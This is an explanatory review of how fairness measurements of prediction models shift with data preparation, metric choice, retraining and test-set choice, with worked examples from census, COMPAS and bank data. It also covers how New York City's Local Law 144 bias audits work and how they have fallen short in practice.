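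Label shift is a change in how many people have each label, but not in what the people with a given label are like. It leaves error rates unchanged for the same reason that random resampling within labels does. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both white and Black people. Over four years, the share earning more than $50,000 rises from 40% to 45% among white people and from 28% to 33% among Black people. If the only change is label shift, the model's true and false positive rates stay the same in both groups.

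| | White people, before / after | Black people, before / after | Gap, before / after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% / 45% | 28% / 33% | 12 / 12 |
| Selection rate | 30% / 32.5% | 24% / 26.5% | 6 / 6 |
| Accuracy | 78% / 76.5% | 81.6% / 80.1% | 3.6 / 3.6 |

Accuracy falls by 1.5 points in both groups because the model classifies high earners less accurately than everyone else, and there are now more high earners. The gap in selection rates does not change because both base rates rose by the same amount.

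Real data meet these conditions only roughly. People who have just passed $50,000 probably differ from those who passed it years earlier. Chen and colleagues also show that gaps between women and men grew in some states from 2014 to 2018, so a national figure can stay steady while state figures change.

Later work also finds larger differences between places than between years. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares moving a model from 2016 to 2018 with moving it from Michigan to California. On the income task, every method's results varied more between states than between years. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) extends the comparison of the data to 2021 and also finds smaller changes over time than between locations.

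Gaps that are stable over four years may still change over decades. Ding and colleagues compared the rebuilt 1994 file with national data from 2018 and found that disparities had not shrunk.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| TPR, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| TPR, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Difference (points) | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor social progress automatically removes disparities. The 2018 gap shows that even a dataset of 1.6 million people can produce a large disparity. The comparison with 1994 is weaker evidence about social progress, because both years use a cutoff of $50,000, which was at the 76th percentile of income in 1994 but only at about the 63rd among the workers in the 2018 data. Some of the increase in the gap may therefore come from the lower relative cutoff, since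 they had already shown that changing the cutoff alone can change the result. If the 1994 test set was the same size as in the cutoff experiment, the increase of 3.3 points could also be due to chance.

### Language models asked to predict income

Researchers also give census records to language models as text. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) introduces folktexts, which turns ACS records into questions and computes a score from the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. Models trained only to predict text gave scores that were too uncertain. Models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Instruction training usually made calibration worse on those questions but better when the researchers asked the model to state a probability as a number. The format of the question can therefore change the result of a calibration test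 on the same records.

The prompt also determines what information the model receives about a person's group. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) tests models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on Adult and the ACS income task, and removes sex and race from the records. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. Neither approach guarantees that sex and race have no effect on the model's predictions. For example, Adult's family relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so an auditor who deletes only the sex column still reveals many people's sex.

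*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* measures gaps between women and men on Adult and between five racial groups on the ACS data. Its results on the two datasets are also not directly comparable, because a difference between them could come from the groups, the year or the position of the cutoff.

The cutoff creates another problem for language models. A conventional model learns from the training data how common incomes above $50,000 are, but a language model may rely on wage information from the text it was trained on. If the prompt doesn't mention that the records are from 1994, the model may apply more recent wage levels and predict too many high incomes. Adult has also been public since the 1990s, so the training text may have included the records and their labels, in which case the model's accuracy would partly reflect memorization.

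These studies examine how to question or correct a language model. They don't test how its fairness changes with the cutoff, state or year, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2021 findings about states and years. The finding about the cutoff still applies to language models, because it follows partly from the labels. On Adult, a language model that answered "no" to every question would also be about 76% accurate and satisfy demographic parity perfectly.

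## Data preparation and scoring choices tested in combination

Most of the census experiments changed one choice at a time, such as the income cutoff or the state. A real audit involves many choices, and the effect of one can depend on another, so some researchers have tested choices in combination. They found that choices with little effect on a model's measured performance can move its fairness score from nearly perfect to nearly the worst possible.

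### Seven versions of one bank dataset

The Bank Marketing dataset records phone calls in which a Portuguese bank offered people a long-term deposit, and the task is to predict who signed up. Simson, Fabris and Kern found nine fairness papers that used the dataset and had prepared it in seven different ways. Between them, the papers used two of the four official versions of the file. Some compared people by age, others by job or marital status, and one by both age and job. The papers that used age split people into two groups in three different ways. The count of seven is a minimum because it ignores differences in which other columns each paper used.

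Simson, Fabris and Kern trained 13 models on each version, averaged the results over 10 random splits of the data, and ranked the models by F1 and by "equalized odds difference". The formula they give for the second measure covers only true positive rates, so it tests equal opportunity. They then compared the rankings between versions using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

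Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are in opposite order, and near 0 if they are unrelated. An invented example with five models shows the calculation.

| Model | Rank on version 1 | Rank on version 2, by F1 | Rank on version 2, by fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
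| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Σd² | | 4 | 20 |
| ρ | | 0.8 | 0 |

In this simplified example, the models rank in the same order by F1 and by fairness on version 1. On version 2, the model that ranked first is still near the top by F1 but has fallen to fourth by fairness.

In the Bank Marketing experiment, the average correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for fairness. As a rough guide, the model with the best F1 on one version would come between second and third of 13 on another. The fairest model would come about seventh, no better than a model picked at random. The correlations varied a lot between pairs of versions, and some were negative. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

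Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because the model that is fairest between age groups need not be the fairest between married and single people. A developer who knows which groups matter can therefore ignore some of the versions. Chance probably explains another part. The fairest and least fair models on a version differed by only 10 points on average, so small errors could reorder the models. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which Simson, Fabris and Kern attribute to the larger number of people used to calculate each selection rate.

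A reader often cannot tell which version a paper used. Simson, Fabris and Kern checked 262 experiments across many datasets, and half did not clearly state which features the model used. Documentation alone would not prevent errors, since ten of the 22 papers that used German Credit, another popular dataset, reported extracting each person's sex from a column that does not contain it.

### How a multiverse analysis works

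The seven bank versions came from papers that happened to exist. A multiverse analysis instead tests every combination of choices on a list. Psychologists developed the method to check whether a finding depends on how researchers prepared their data. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness in six steps:

1. List the decisions involved in building and testing the model, with the plausible options for each.
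2. Combine every option with every other. Each combination is a "universe".
3. Train and test a model in each universe, and record its performance and its score on one fairness metric.
4. Examine how much the fairness scores vary.
5. Calculate how much of the variation each decision explains, alone and together with others.
6. Look closely at the decisions that explain the most.

They applied it to the folktables task of predicting who has public health insurance, and varied nine design decisions.

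| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Features to remove | none, race, sex, both | 4 |
| Racial groups to drop from training | none, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, "Some Other Race" | 5 |
| Rescale numerical columns | no, yes | 2 |
| Form of age | exact, ten-year bands, three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
| Form of income | exact, $10,000 bands, three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
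| Form of ordered categories | separate yes-or-no columns, one numbered column | 2 |
| Model type | logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting, elastic net | 4 |
| Split into training and test data | random, or with matching shares of each label, each race or each combination | 4 |
| Decision threshold | a score of 0.5, or a cutoff that classifies the lowest 10% or 25% as uninsured | 3 |

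Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 61,440 universes. The fairness metric was the largest difference in either true or false positive rates between any two of nine racial groups, and it ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Most universes had similar F1 scores but very different fairness scores, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15, so a developer could often choose a fairer model with little loss in performance. But a model with a fairness score near 0 can still be a poor one. Some models had an F1 of 0, meaning they correctly identified nobody with insurance, and such a model can pass for the same reason as the constant "no" on Adult.

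Two decisions and their combination explained 77% of the variation.

| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| How to split the data | 37.5% |
| Split and threshold in combination | 31.3% |
| Decision threshold | 8.1% |
| Each of the other 508 decisions or combinations | under 1% |

The threshold and the kind of data split together had a large effect on the fairness score. When the threshold classified only the lowest 10% as uninsured, the average score was 0.99 with a split that kept the same share of each label in the training and test data, and between 0.21 and 0.25 with the other three kinds of split.

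Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call the importance of the split surprising. It probably mattered because a few people in the smallest racial group determined the score. That group made up about 0.01% of the training data, which would be three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of the three has insurance and the model classifies that person as uninsured, the group's true positive rate is 0. A threshold that classifies 90% of people as insured gives most other groups a true positive rate close to 1, so the gap is also close to 1. If the split puts that person in the training data, the gap disappears.

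The same decisions remained important when the analysis was repeated with five random seeds. Chance could still explain why the split matters, because under every seed, each way of splitting the data produces a different test set. The split would appear important even if a different option came out worst each time.

Running 61,440 universes takes a lot of computing power, but a random 1% of them gave nearly the same estimates for the most important decisions. That sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

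### One model with 28 scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern also kept each model fixed and changed only how they tested it. They either compared all nine racial groups, or compared white people with everyone else. They either left the groups dropped from training in the test set or removed them from it too. They tested each model on everyone or on one of six narrower populations, such as residents of San Francisco or US citizens. This gave 28 scores per model. For 95% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9.

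One model with a typical spread scored 0.64 on the full test set in a comparison of all nine groups, and 0.02 in a comparison of white people with everyone else. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would fail the first test and pass the second. Removing the two smallest groups, which made up about 0.33% of the data, roughly halved the nine-group score. This supports the explanation that very small groups cause much of the variation.

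A company could search the 28 scores for a flattering one and report only that, which Simson, Pfisterer and Kern call "fairness hacking". Reporting all 28 would make this harder, and it takes little computing power because it doesn't require retraining the model.

### Whether unreasonable combinations inflate the spread

One objection to these results is that many of the combinations are bad practice. Nobody should judge a tool meant for a whole state by its results in San Francisco, or drop a racial group because it is small. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern agree that some of their options are "highly questionable" and included them to show their effects. But each option counts equally in the analysis, so adding poor options can widen the range of scores. The list of options also affects how important each decision looks. For instance, a threshold of 0.5 and one that classifies 90% of people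 as insured are two different policies, and including both makes the threshold look more important.

The objection holds for the full range from 0 to 1, but the problem remains. Even when we score everyone in the test set instead of a narrower population, the typical model gets 0.64 or 0.02 depending on how the auditor groups people by race. Both groupings are defensible but flawed. Comparing white people with everyone else can hide harm to one minority, and comparing all nine groups can make the result depend on three people. Reporting each group's error rates with an interval, as with the small groups in the COMPAS file, avoids both flaws. The objection is also weaker against the Bank Marketing experiment, where every version came from a published paper.

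A multiverse analysis cannot determine which options are right. It covers only the listed decisions, and this one used a single fairness metric and a single task, so the split may matter much less elsewhere. If 70% of combinations pass, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the model is fair, because adding or removing options would change the figure. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern warn against simply choosing the combination with the best score.

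### How many metrics really differ

In *Fair Enough: Searching for Sufficient Measures of Fairness*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether the dozens of available fairness metrics measure different things. They compared 26 classification metrics from AI Fairness 360 on seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and two bias-corrected models, using 25 different splits of the data. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of metrics and grouped those that rose and fell together.

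The 26 metrics formed seven clusters. The last column shows each cluster's result for the uncorrected model trained on COMPAS data. The tolerance was 0.1 for most metrics, while ratios passed if they were between 0.8 and 1.2.

| What the cluster measures | Metrics | COMPAS verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall errors, and how often negative predictions are wrong | 4 | Fair |
| Average gap in error rates, and differences across combined groups | 2 | Unfair |
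| How unequally individuals benefit from the predictions | 3 | Unfair |
| How often positive predictions are wrong | 2 | Fair |
| Gaps in true positive, false positive and selection rates | 8 | Unfair |
| The part of individual inequality that lies between groups | 6 | Fair |
| Overall selection rate | 1 | Unfair |

The measures used by the two sides of the COMPAS dispute fall into separate clusters here. Northpointe's measure, PPV, is grouped with how often positive predictions are wrong, while ProPublica's error rates are grouped with the gaps in selection rates. Reweighing, which gives some training records more weight, reduced the gap in true positive rates, part of ProPublica's cluster, from 27 points to almost zero. But it increased the gap in how often positive predictions were wrong from 4 points to 14, which changed the verdict on that measure from fair to unfair.

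The share of metrics with an "unfair" result ranged from 23% to 77% across the seven datasets. Some of the disagreement between metrics comes from their tolerances rather than from different ideas of fairness. For example, the study's coefficient of variation is twice the square root of its generalized entropy index, so the two contain the same information. On the heart disease data, the index was 0.09 and passed, while the coefficient was 0.60 and failed. The overall selection rate failed on all seven datasets, but it does not compare groups, and a model fails this test if it selects more than 10% of people.

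Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant cluster. This works well for checking whether a change to a model helps, but it is risky for a final judgment of whether the model is fair. Gaps in selection rates and error rates fell in the same cluster partly because base rates hardly change when a researcher splits a single dataset in different ways. When base rates differ, as in the earlier example with groups A and B, a model can pass one test and fail the other.

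### The Fairness Disagreement Index

In April 2026, Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposed a single number for how much metrics conflict. The calculation starts with each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, and rescales each metric so that the lowest group has 0 and the highest has 1. For every pair of metrics, it finds two averages over the groups: D, the difference between the rescaled values, and R, the difference between the groups' ranks. The index is the average over all pairs of:

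0.5 × D + 0.5 × R

A score of 0 means complete agreement. With three metrics and four groups, the formula cannot give more than about 1.17.

Alsayed tested face recognition models, which decide whether two photos show the same person, on the public photo collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. The collection has no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for the FaceNet model at the main thresholds tested, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for the ArcFace model. Alsayed concludes that the metrics disagree substantially whichever model is used.

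These scores may overstate the disagreement, because Alsayed does not mention reversing accuracy before comparing the metrics. The reversal is needed because high accuracy is good, whereas a high error rate is bad.

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

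By all three metrics, the model works best for the first group and worst for the last. The index for these figures is 0.02 when accuracy is reversed and 0.91, much closer to the published scores, when it is not. Failing to reverse accuracy could not explain scores above 1 on its own, because those also require some groups to rank differently on the two error rates. Results for groups based on initials are not evidence of how often metrics give conflicting results for groups defined by race or sex.

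The index and the clusters measure different things, so their results are compatible. Majumder and colleagues ignored the direction of a correlation, so two metrics that always move in opposite directions belong to the same cluster. The index would treat the same pair as strongly disagreeing. The clusters also show how metrics change when someone retrains a model, while the index compares how metrics rank groups for one model at one threshold. Both studies are consistent with the metrics reflecting a smaller number of distinct ideas of fairness, which still lead to opposite verdicts.

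### How much changes with retraining alone

A fairness score can also change when a developer makes every choice the same way and only the sample of training data differs. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by drawing 101 random samples from the same training data and training a model on each. For every person in the test set, they calculated "self-consistency", the chance that two of the models agree:

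self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them predict label 0 and label 1. If all 101 models agree, the result is 1. If 82 predict one label and 19 the other, it is about 0.7. An even split gives about 0.5, which means the prediction depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

With random forests trained on COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one close to 0.5. The distribution of self-consistency was almost the same for both racial groups, so a metric that compares groups would not reveal that the predictions were unstable. On Adult, most people's predictions were stable, but men's were less stable than women's.

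Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. They report that once they took this instability into account, the gaps between groups were close to zero on almost every dataset, even without any method for reducing bias. Adult was one of two exceptions. They conclude, as does *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, that researchers who compare only a few trained models can mistake chance for unfairness, and that many methods for reducing bias may therefore be unnecessary.

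The evidence that chance affects such comparisons is stronger than the evidence that methods for reducing bias are unnecessary. The averaged results leave out the people for whom the combined model made no prediction. With random forests, that would be almost half of the COMPAS test set, and someone still has to decide those cases. On Adult, the models would have been wrong about close to 40% of the people left out, compared with 17% of everyone. Withholding predictions therefore changes the test set as well as the model, and an audit of the remaining people gives little information about the rest.

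The result also depends on whether the auditor expresses the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. On New York mortgage data, single models had an average false negative rate of 10.1% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and 9.4% for others. Among the people for whom the combined model made a prediction, the rates were 3.3% and 2.2%. Both groups had lower error rates, and a gap of 1.1 points is small. But the ratio between the groups' rates rose from 1.07 to 1.5, so an auditor who used ratios would find the combined model less fair.

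### Matched test sets

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the test set instead of the model. They argue that a random test set contains the same historical bias as the training data, so it may not represent the people a model will assess in future. To address this, they use propensity score matching, a method from medical and social research. A propensity score is a person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, given their other characteristics. Researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar scores, because the two groups should then be alike in other ways.

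Peng and colleagues matched people across groups, for example men with women, and tested models only on the matched people. They compared this with three simpler ways of choosing a test set. The table gives the gaps between men and women on the Adult dataset, in percentage points.

| Test set | Share of people kept | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 23 | 19 |
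| Matched men and women | 19% | 3 | 0 |
| Equal numbers with each income label | 49% | 23 | 16 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 67% | 26 | 11 |
| Equal numbers by both label and sex | 15% | 21 | 14 |

The published table appears to swap the names of the third and fourth test sets, and the table above corrects this. About 24% of people in Adult have the high-income label, so a set with equal numbers of each label can keep only about 48% of the dataset. With the names corrected, the true positive gap is the same in the label-balanced set as in the full set, as it should be after random resampling within each label.

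The matching method makes it nearly inevitable that the model will appear almost fair on the matched set, which is meant to compare similar people. According to the published algorithm, Peng and colleagues matched men and women on their estimated chance of having a high income. Researchers would normally match them on their chance of being a woman, estimated from their other characteristics. Because a model had already given the matched men and women similar scores, they will usually receive the same prediction, and their selection rates will be nearly equal however biased the model is. The gap in selection rates was zero in all eight comparisons they ran, across six datasets.

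Matching people who receive the same prediction cannot establish that they do not suffer from discrimination, although Peng and colleagues describe matched people that way. Suppose a model underrates every woman, so that a woman who deserves a score of 0.7 receives 0.5. The method matches her with a man who deserves and receives 0.5, and the test does not detect the bias because their predictions are equal.

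Peng and colleagues' results for true positive rates are more informative, because equal selection rates do not force true positive rates to be equal. Matching reduced the gap in true positive rates by 58% on average, but increased it by half on a medical survey dataset. They also suggest plotting a model's fairness score against the share of unmatched people in the test set. With a better matching method, this plot could show an auditor how much the audit's result depends on who is in the test set.

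## Audit rules that fix the metric and the data in advance

An audited party that picks its own metric or sample can look fairer than it is. One safeguard is a multiverse analysis, and another is a law that fixes those choices before anyone sees the results. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, one of the first US laws on AI in employment, fixes the metric for audits of hiring tools but leaves employers and auditors considerable freedom over the data.

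### What Local Law 144 requires

The yearly independent audit covers automated tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion, and employers must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The table summarizes the main requirements in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

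| Choice | What the rules say |
|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio, which compares each group with the most selected group |
| Tools that give scores | The share of a group scoring above the median of all applicants replaces the selection rate |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two |
| Pass mark | None |
| Small groups | The auditor may omit the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and publish the group's size and rate |
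| Unknown sex or race | The auditor leaves these people out and reports how many there are |
| Data | Records from real use of the tool, by one or more employers |
| Other employers' data | Allowed if the employer gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool |
| Test data | Allowed if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, with an explanation of where the test data came from |

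Because there is no pass mark, an employer can publish a very unequal result and keep using the tool. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Ten of the 14 combinations of sex and race have ratios below 0.8. An employer that published these results would satisfy the audit requirement, although applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

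The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a score and an interview equally therefore needs no audit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost almost $550,000.

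### One group of applicants under two metrics

Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants for one employer. In this invented example, we know who is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 120 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 72 |
| Unqualified and selected | 20 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |

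Under Local Law 144, the employer publishes the selection rates and the impact ratios. The impact ratio for women is 0.84, above the usual rule of thumb of 0.8. But the tool selects 80% of qualified men and only 60% of qualified women, so it fails equal opportunity. The impact ratio understates the problem because a larger share of the women are qualified. If the tool had selected 80% of qualified women and 20% of unqualified women, as it did for men, it would have selected 56% of women overall, more than the 50% of men.

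The city's choice of selection rates is practical because an auditor can calculate them without knowing whether rejected applicants would have done the job well. Real employers rarely learn this, so an auditor usually cannot calculate a true positive rate.

They do need each applicant's sex and race. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the tool would have selected between 84 and 134 of 250 women, depending on how many of the 50 it selected, and their selection rate divided by the men's would be between 0.67 and 1.07. Readers could not see this range from the published figure of 0.84, although the audit would have to mention the 50 people.

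### Pooling employers and using the median

Two other employers, B and C, use the same tool with different thresholds. Each selects women and men at equal rates. The table shows the results when the auditor pools records from the first employer, A, with those from B or C.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.84 |
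| B alone | 40 of 50 (80%) | 280 of 350 (80%) | 1.00 |
| C alone | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 350 (10%) | 1.00 |
| A and B | 140 of 250 (56%) | 364 of 550 (66%) | 1.18 |
| A and C | 105 of 250 (42%) | 119 of 550 (22%) | 0.52 |

Pooling A with B makes women the favored group, although neither employer selected women at a higher rate than men. Pooling A with C makes the tool look far worse than it was at either company. This happens because most of the women in each pool applied to B or C, not A. B's selection rates were much higher than A's, and C's were much lower. Employer A could publish either pooled audit as long as the auditor had A's records too. Pooling helps measure small groups, but readers need each employer's own ratio beside the pooled one.

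The rule for scores creates a similar mismatch. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, the two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will interview about 12.2% of men and 7.8% of women, a ratio of 0.64.

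### The four-fifths rule and small numbers

The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines on employee selection, issued in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can also defend a test with a low ratio by showing that the test is related to the job.

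The rule works badly for small groups. In DCWP's main example, which has 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women. The tool selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Even if a tool is fair and selects half of everyone, a group of 20 has a 13% chance of a ratio below 0.8, assuming the comparison group is large and its rate is exactly 50%. For a group of 100, the chance is under 2%.

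The rule can also miss a real difference in a large group. The gap between 50% and 42% could be due to chance with 200 men and 200 women, but this is very unlikely with 2,000 of each, even though the ratio is 0.84 in both cases. The federal guidelines let agencies consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

New York's 2% exclusion only partly solves the problem, because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. The auditor could omit the ratio for the 17 Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants. But the 12 Asian women in the "culture fit" example are 7% of the applicants there, so the auditor must report their ratio, even though it depends on just three people scoring above the median. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure well.

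Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows that a model can have a good fairness ratio and still treat every group badly. A model for predicting loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After a correction meant to equalize the rates, the ratio was 0.97. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate.

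### What reviews found about compliance

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the law's definition, so the companies without an audit did not necessarily break the law. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

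In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the better-sounding figure Wright and colleagues had reported earlier, that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8.

Auditors applied even this fixed metric in different ways. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to disagreements about which groups could serve as the comparison. They also found selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. DCWP's own example contains a similar error. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, but its table by race and sex lists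 395 and 172. Using the second pair, which matches the totals for men and women, would lower the Hispanic impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.

The data were a bigger problem than the arithmetic:

- In 83% of audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants. If all the missing people belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If their demographics matched those of the other applicants, 28% could have been.
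- About 16% of the reports used test data. One audit gave invented applicants random scores, which will tend to make any tool look fair.
- Several companies posted audits of tools by HireVue, a hiring software vendor, that appeared to share the same underlying results. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included.

Some companies nevertheless described these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

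The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the report called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP found little non-compliance among 32 companies that had published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. They also report that most test complaints to the city's telephone line never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

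DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Its approach may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and is focusing on algorithmic decisions, among other issues. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

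### Laws that leave the metric open

Federal enforcement has moved in the other direction. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The order did not repeal the federal law on employment discrimination, which has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991, so workers can still sue. It also left Local Law 144 in place, so employers must still publish their ratios.

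Other states have not copied New York's metric. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and has required them to tell workers when they use AI. In June 2026, state officials postponed the detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits, but courts may consider a company's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

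The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the data more closely than the result. Developers of recruitment tools, which the Act classifies as high-risk, must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or a tolerance, so two developers could meet its requirements with different tests. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

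### When balanced data hide discrimination

A developer who finds bias in hiring data may try to fix it by balancing the data. Sariola, Button and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), using data from an experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented resumes to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones. Because the researchers had made the resumes comparable except for the applicant's age, the gap is good evidence of discrimination.

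Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks. To balance the training data, they randomly deleted records of older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had equal callback rates. They then compared false positive rates between the age groups. A positive gap in these rates favors younger applicants.

| Model and test labels | False positive rate gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Random forest, original training data, original test labels | 3.8 |
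| Random forest, balanced training data, original test labels | −3.1 |
| Random forest, balanced training data, corrected test labels | 4.2 |
| Neural network, balanced training data, corrected test labels | 9.5 |

On the original labels, which came from the employers who had discriminated, balancing seemed to remove the random forest's bias against older applicants and even reverse it. Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, and changed test labels until the two age groups had equal callback rates. On the corrected labels, the same random forest still favored younger applicants. The disparity of about 10% that the paper highlights is for the neural network.

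The size of these gaps depends on which labels the researchers changed, and nobody knows which applicants employers rejected because of age. The published algorithm also changes the labels of the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. By the paper's reasoning, it should change the labels of those for whom age mattered most, so this may be a misprint. The models were also weak, with an AUC below 0.6. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that biased labels can reverse a verdict than it does for a true gap of 10 points.

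Local Law 144 avoids this particular problem because selection rates don't depend on labels, but its required groups would have missed age discrimination altogether.

### Guides for choosing a metric

Where the law doesn't name a metric, an auditor can use a decision tree to choose one. The Aequitas toolkit, which Saleiro and colleagues developed, includes a "fairness tree". The user first chooses whether to focus on who gets selected or on errors. A user who chooses errors then answers whether the decision punishes or helps people, and then whose errors matter most. Each set of answers leads to a metric. The Fairness Compass, which Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki published in 2021, includes more questions about the situation, such as whether base rates are equal and whether reliable labels exist.

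In the earlier example of 400 applicants, the audit result depends on the answers. A user who cares about who gets selected would compare selection rates, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.84. A user who cares about qualified applicants would compare true positive rates of 80% and 60%. A user who cares about the people the tool rejected would find that 20% of the rejected men and 41% of the rejected women were qualified. The last two results count against the tool.

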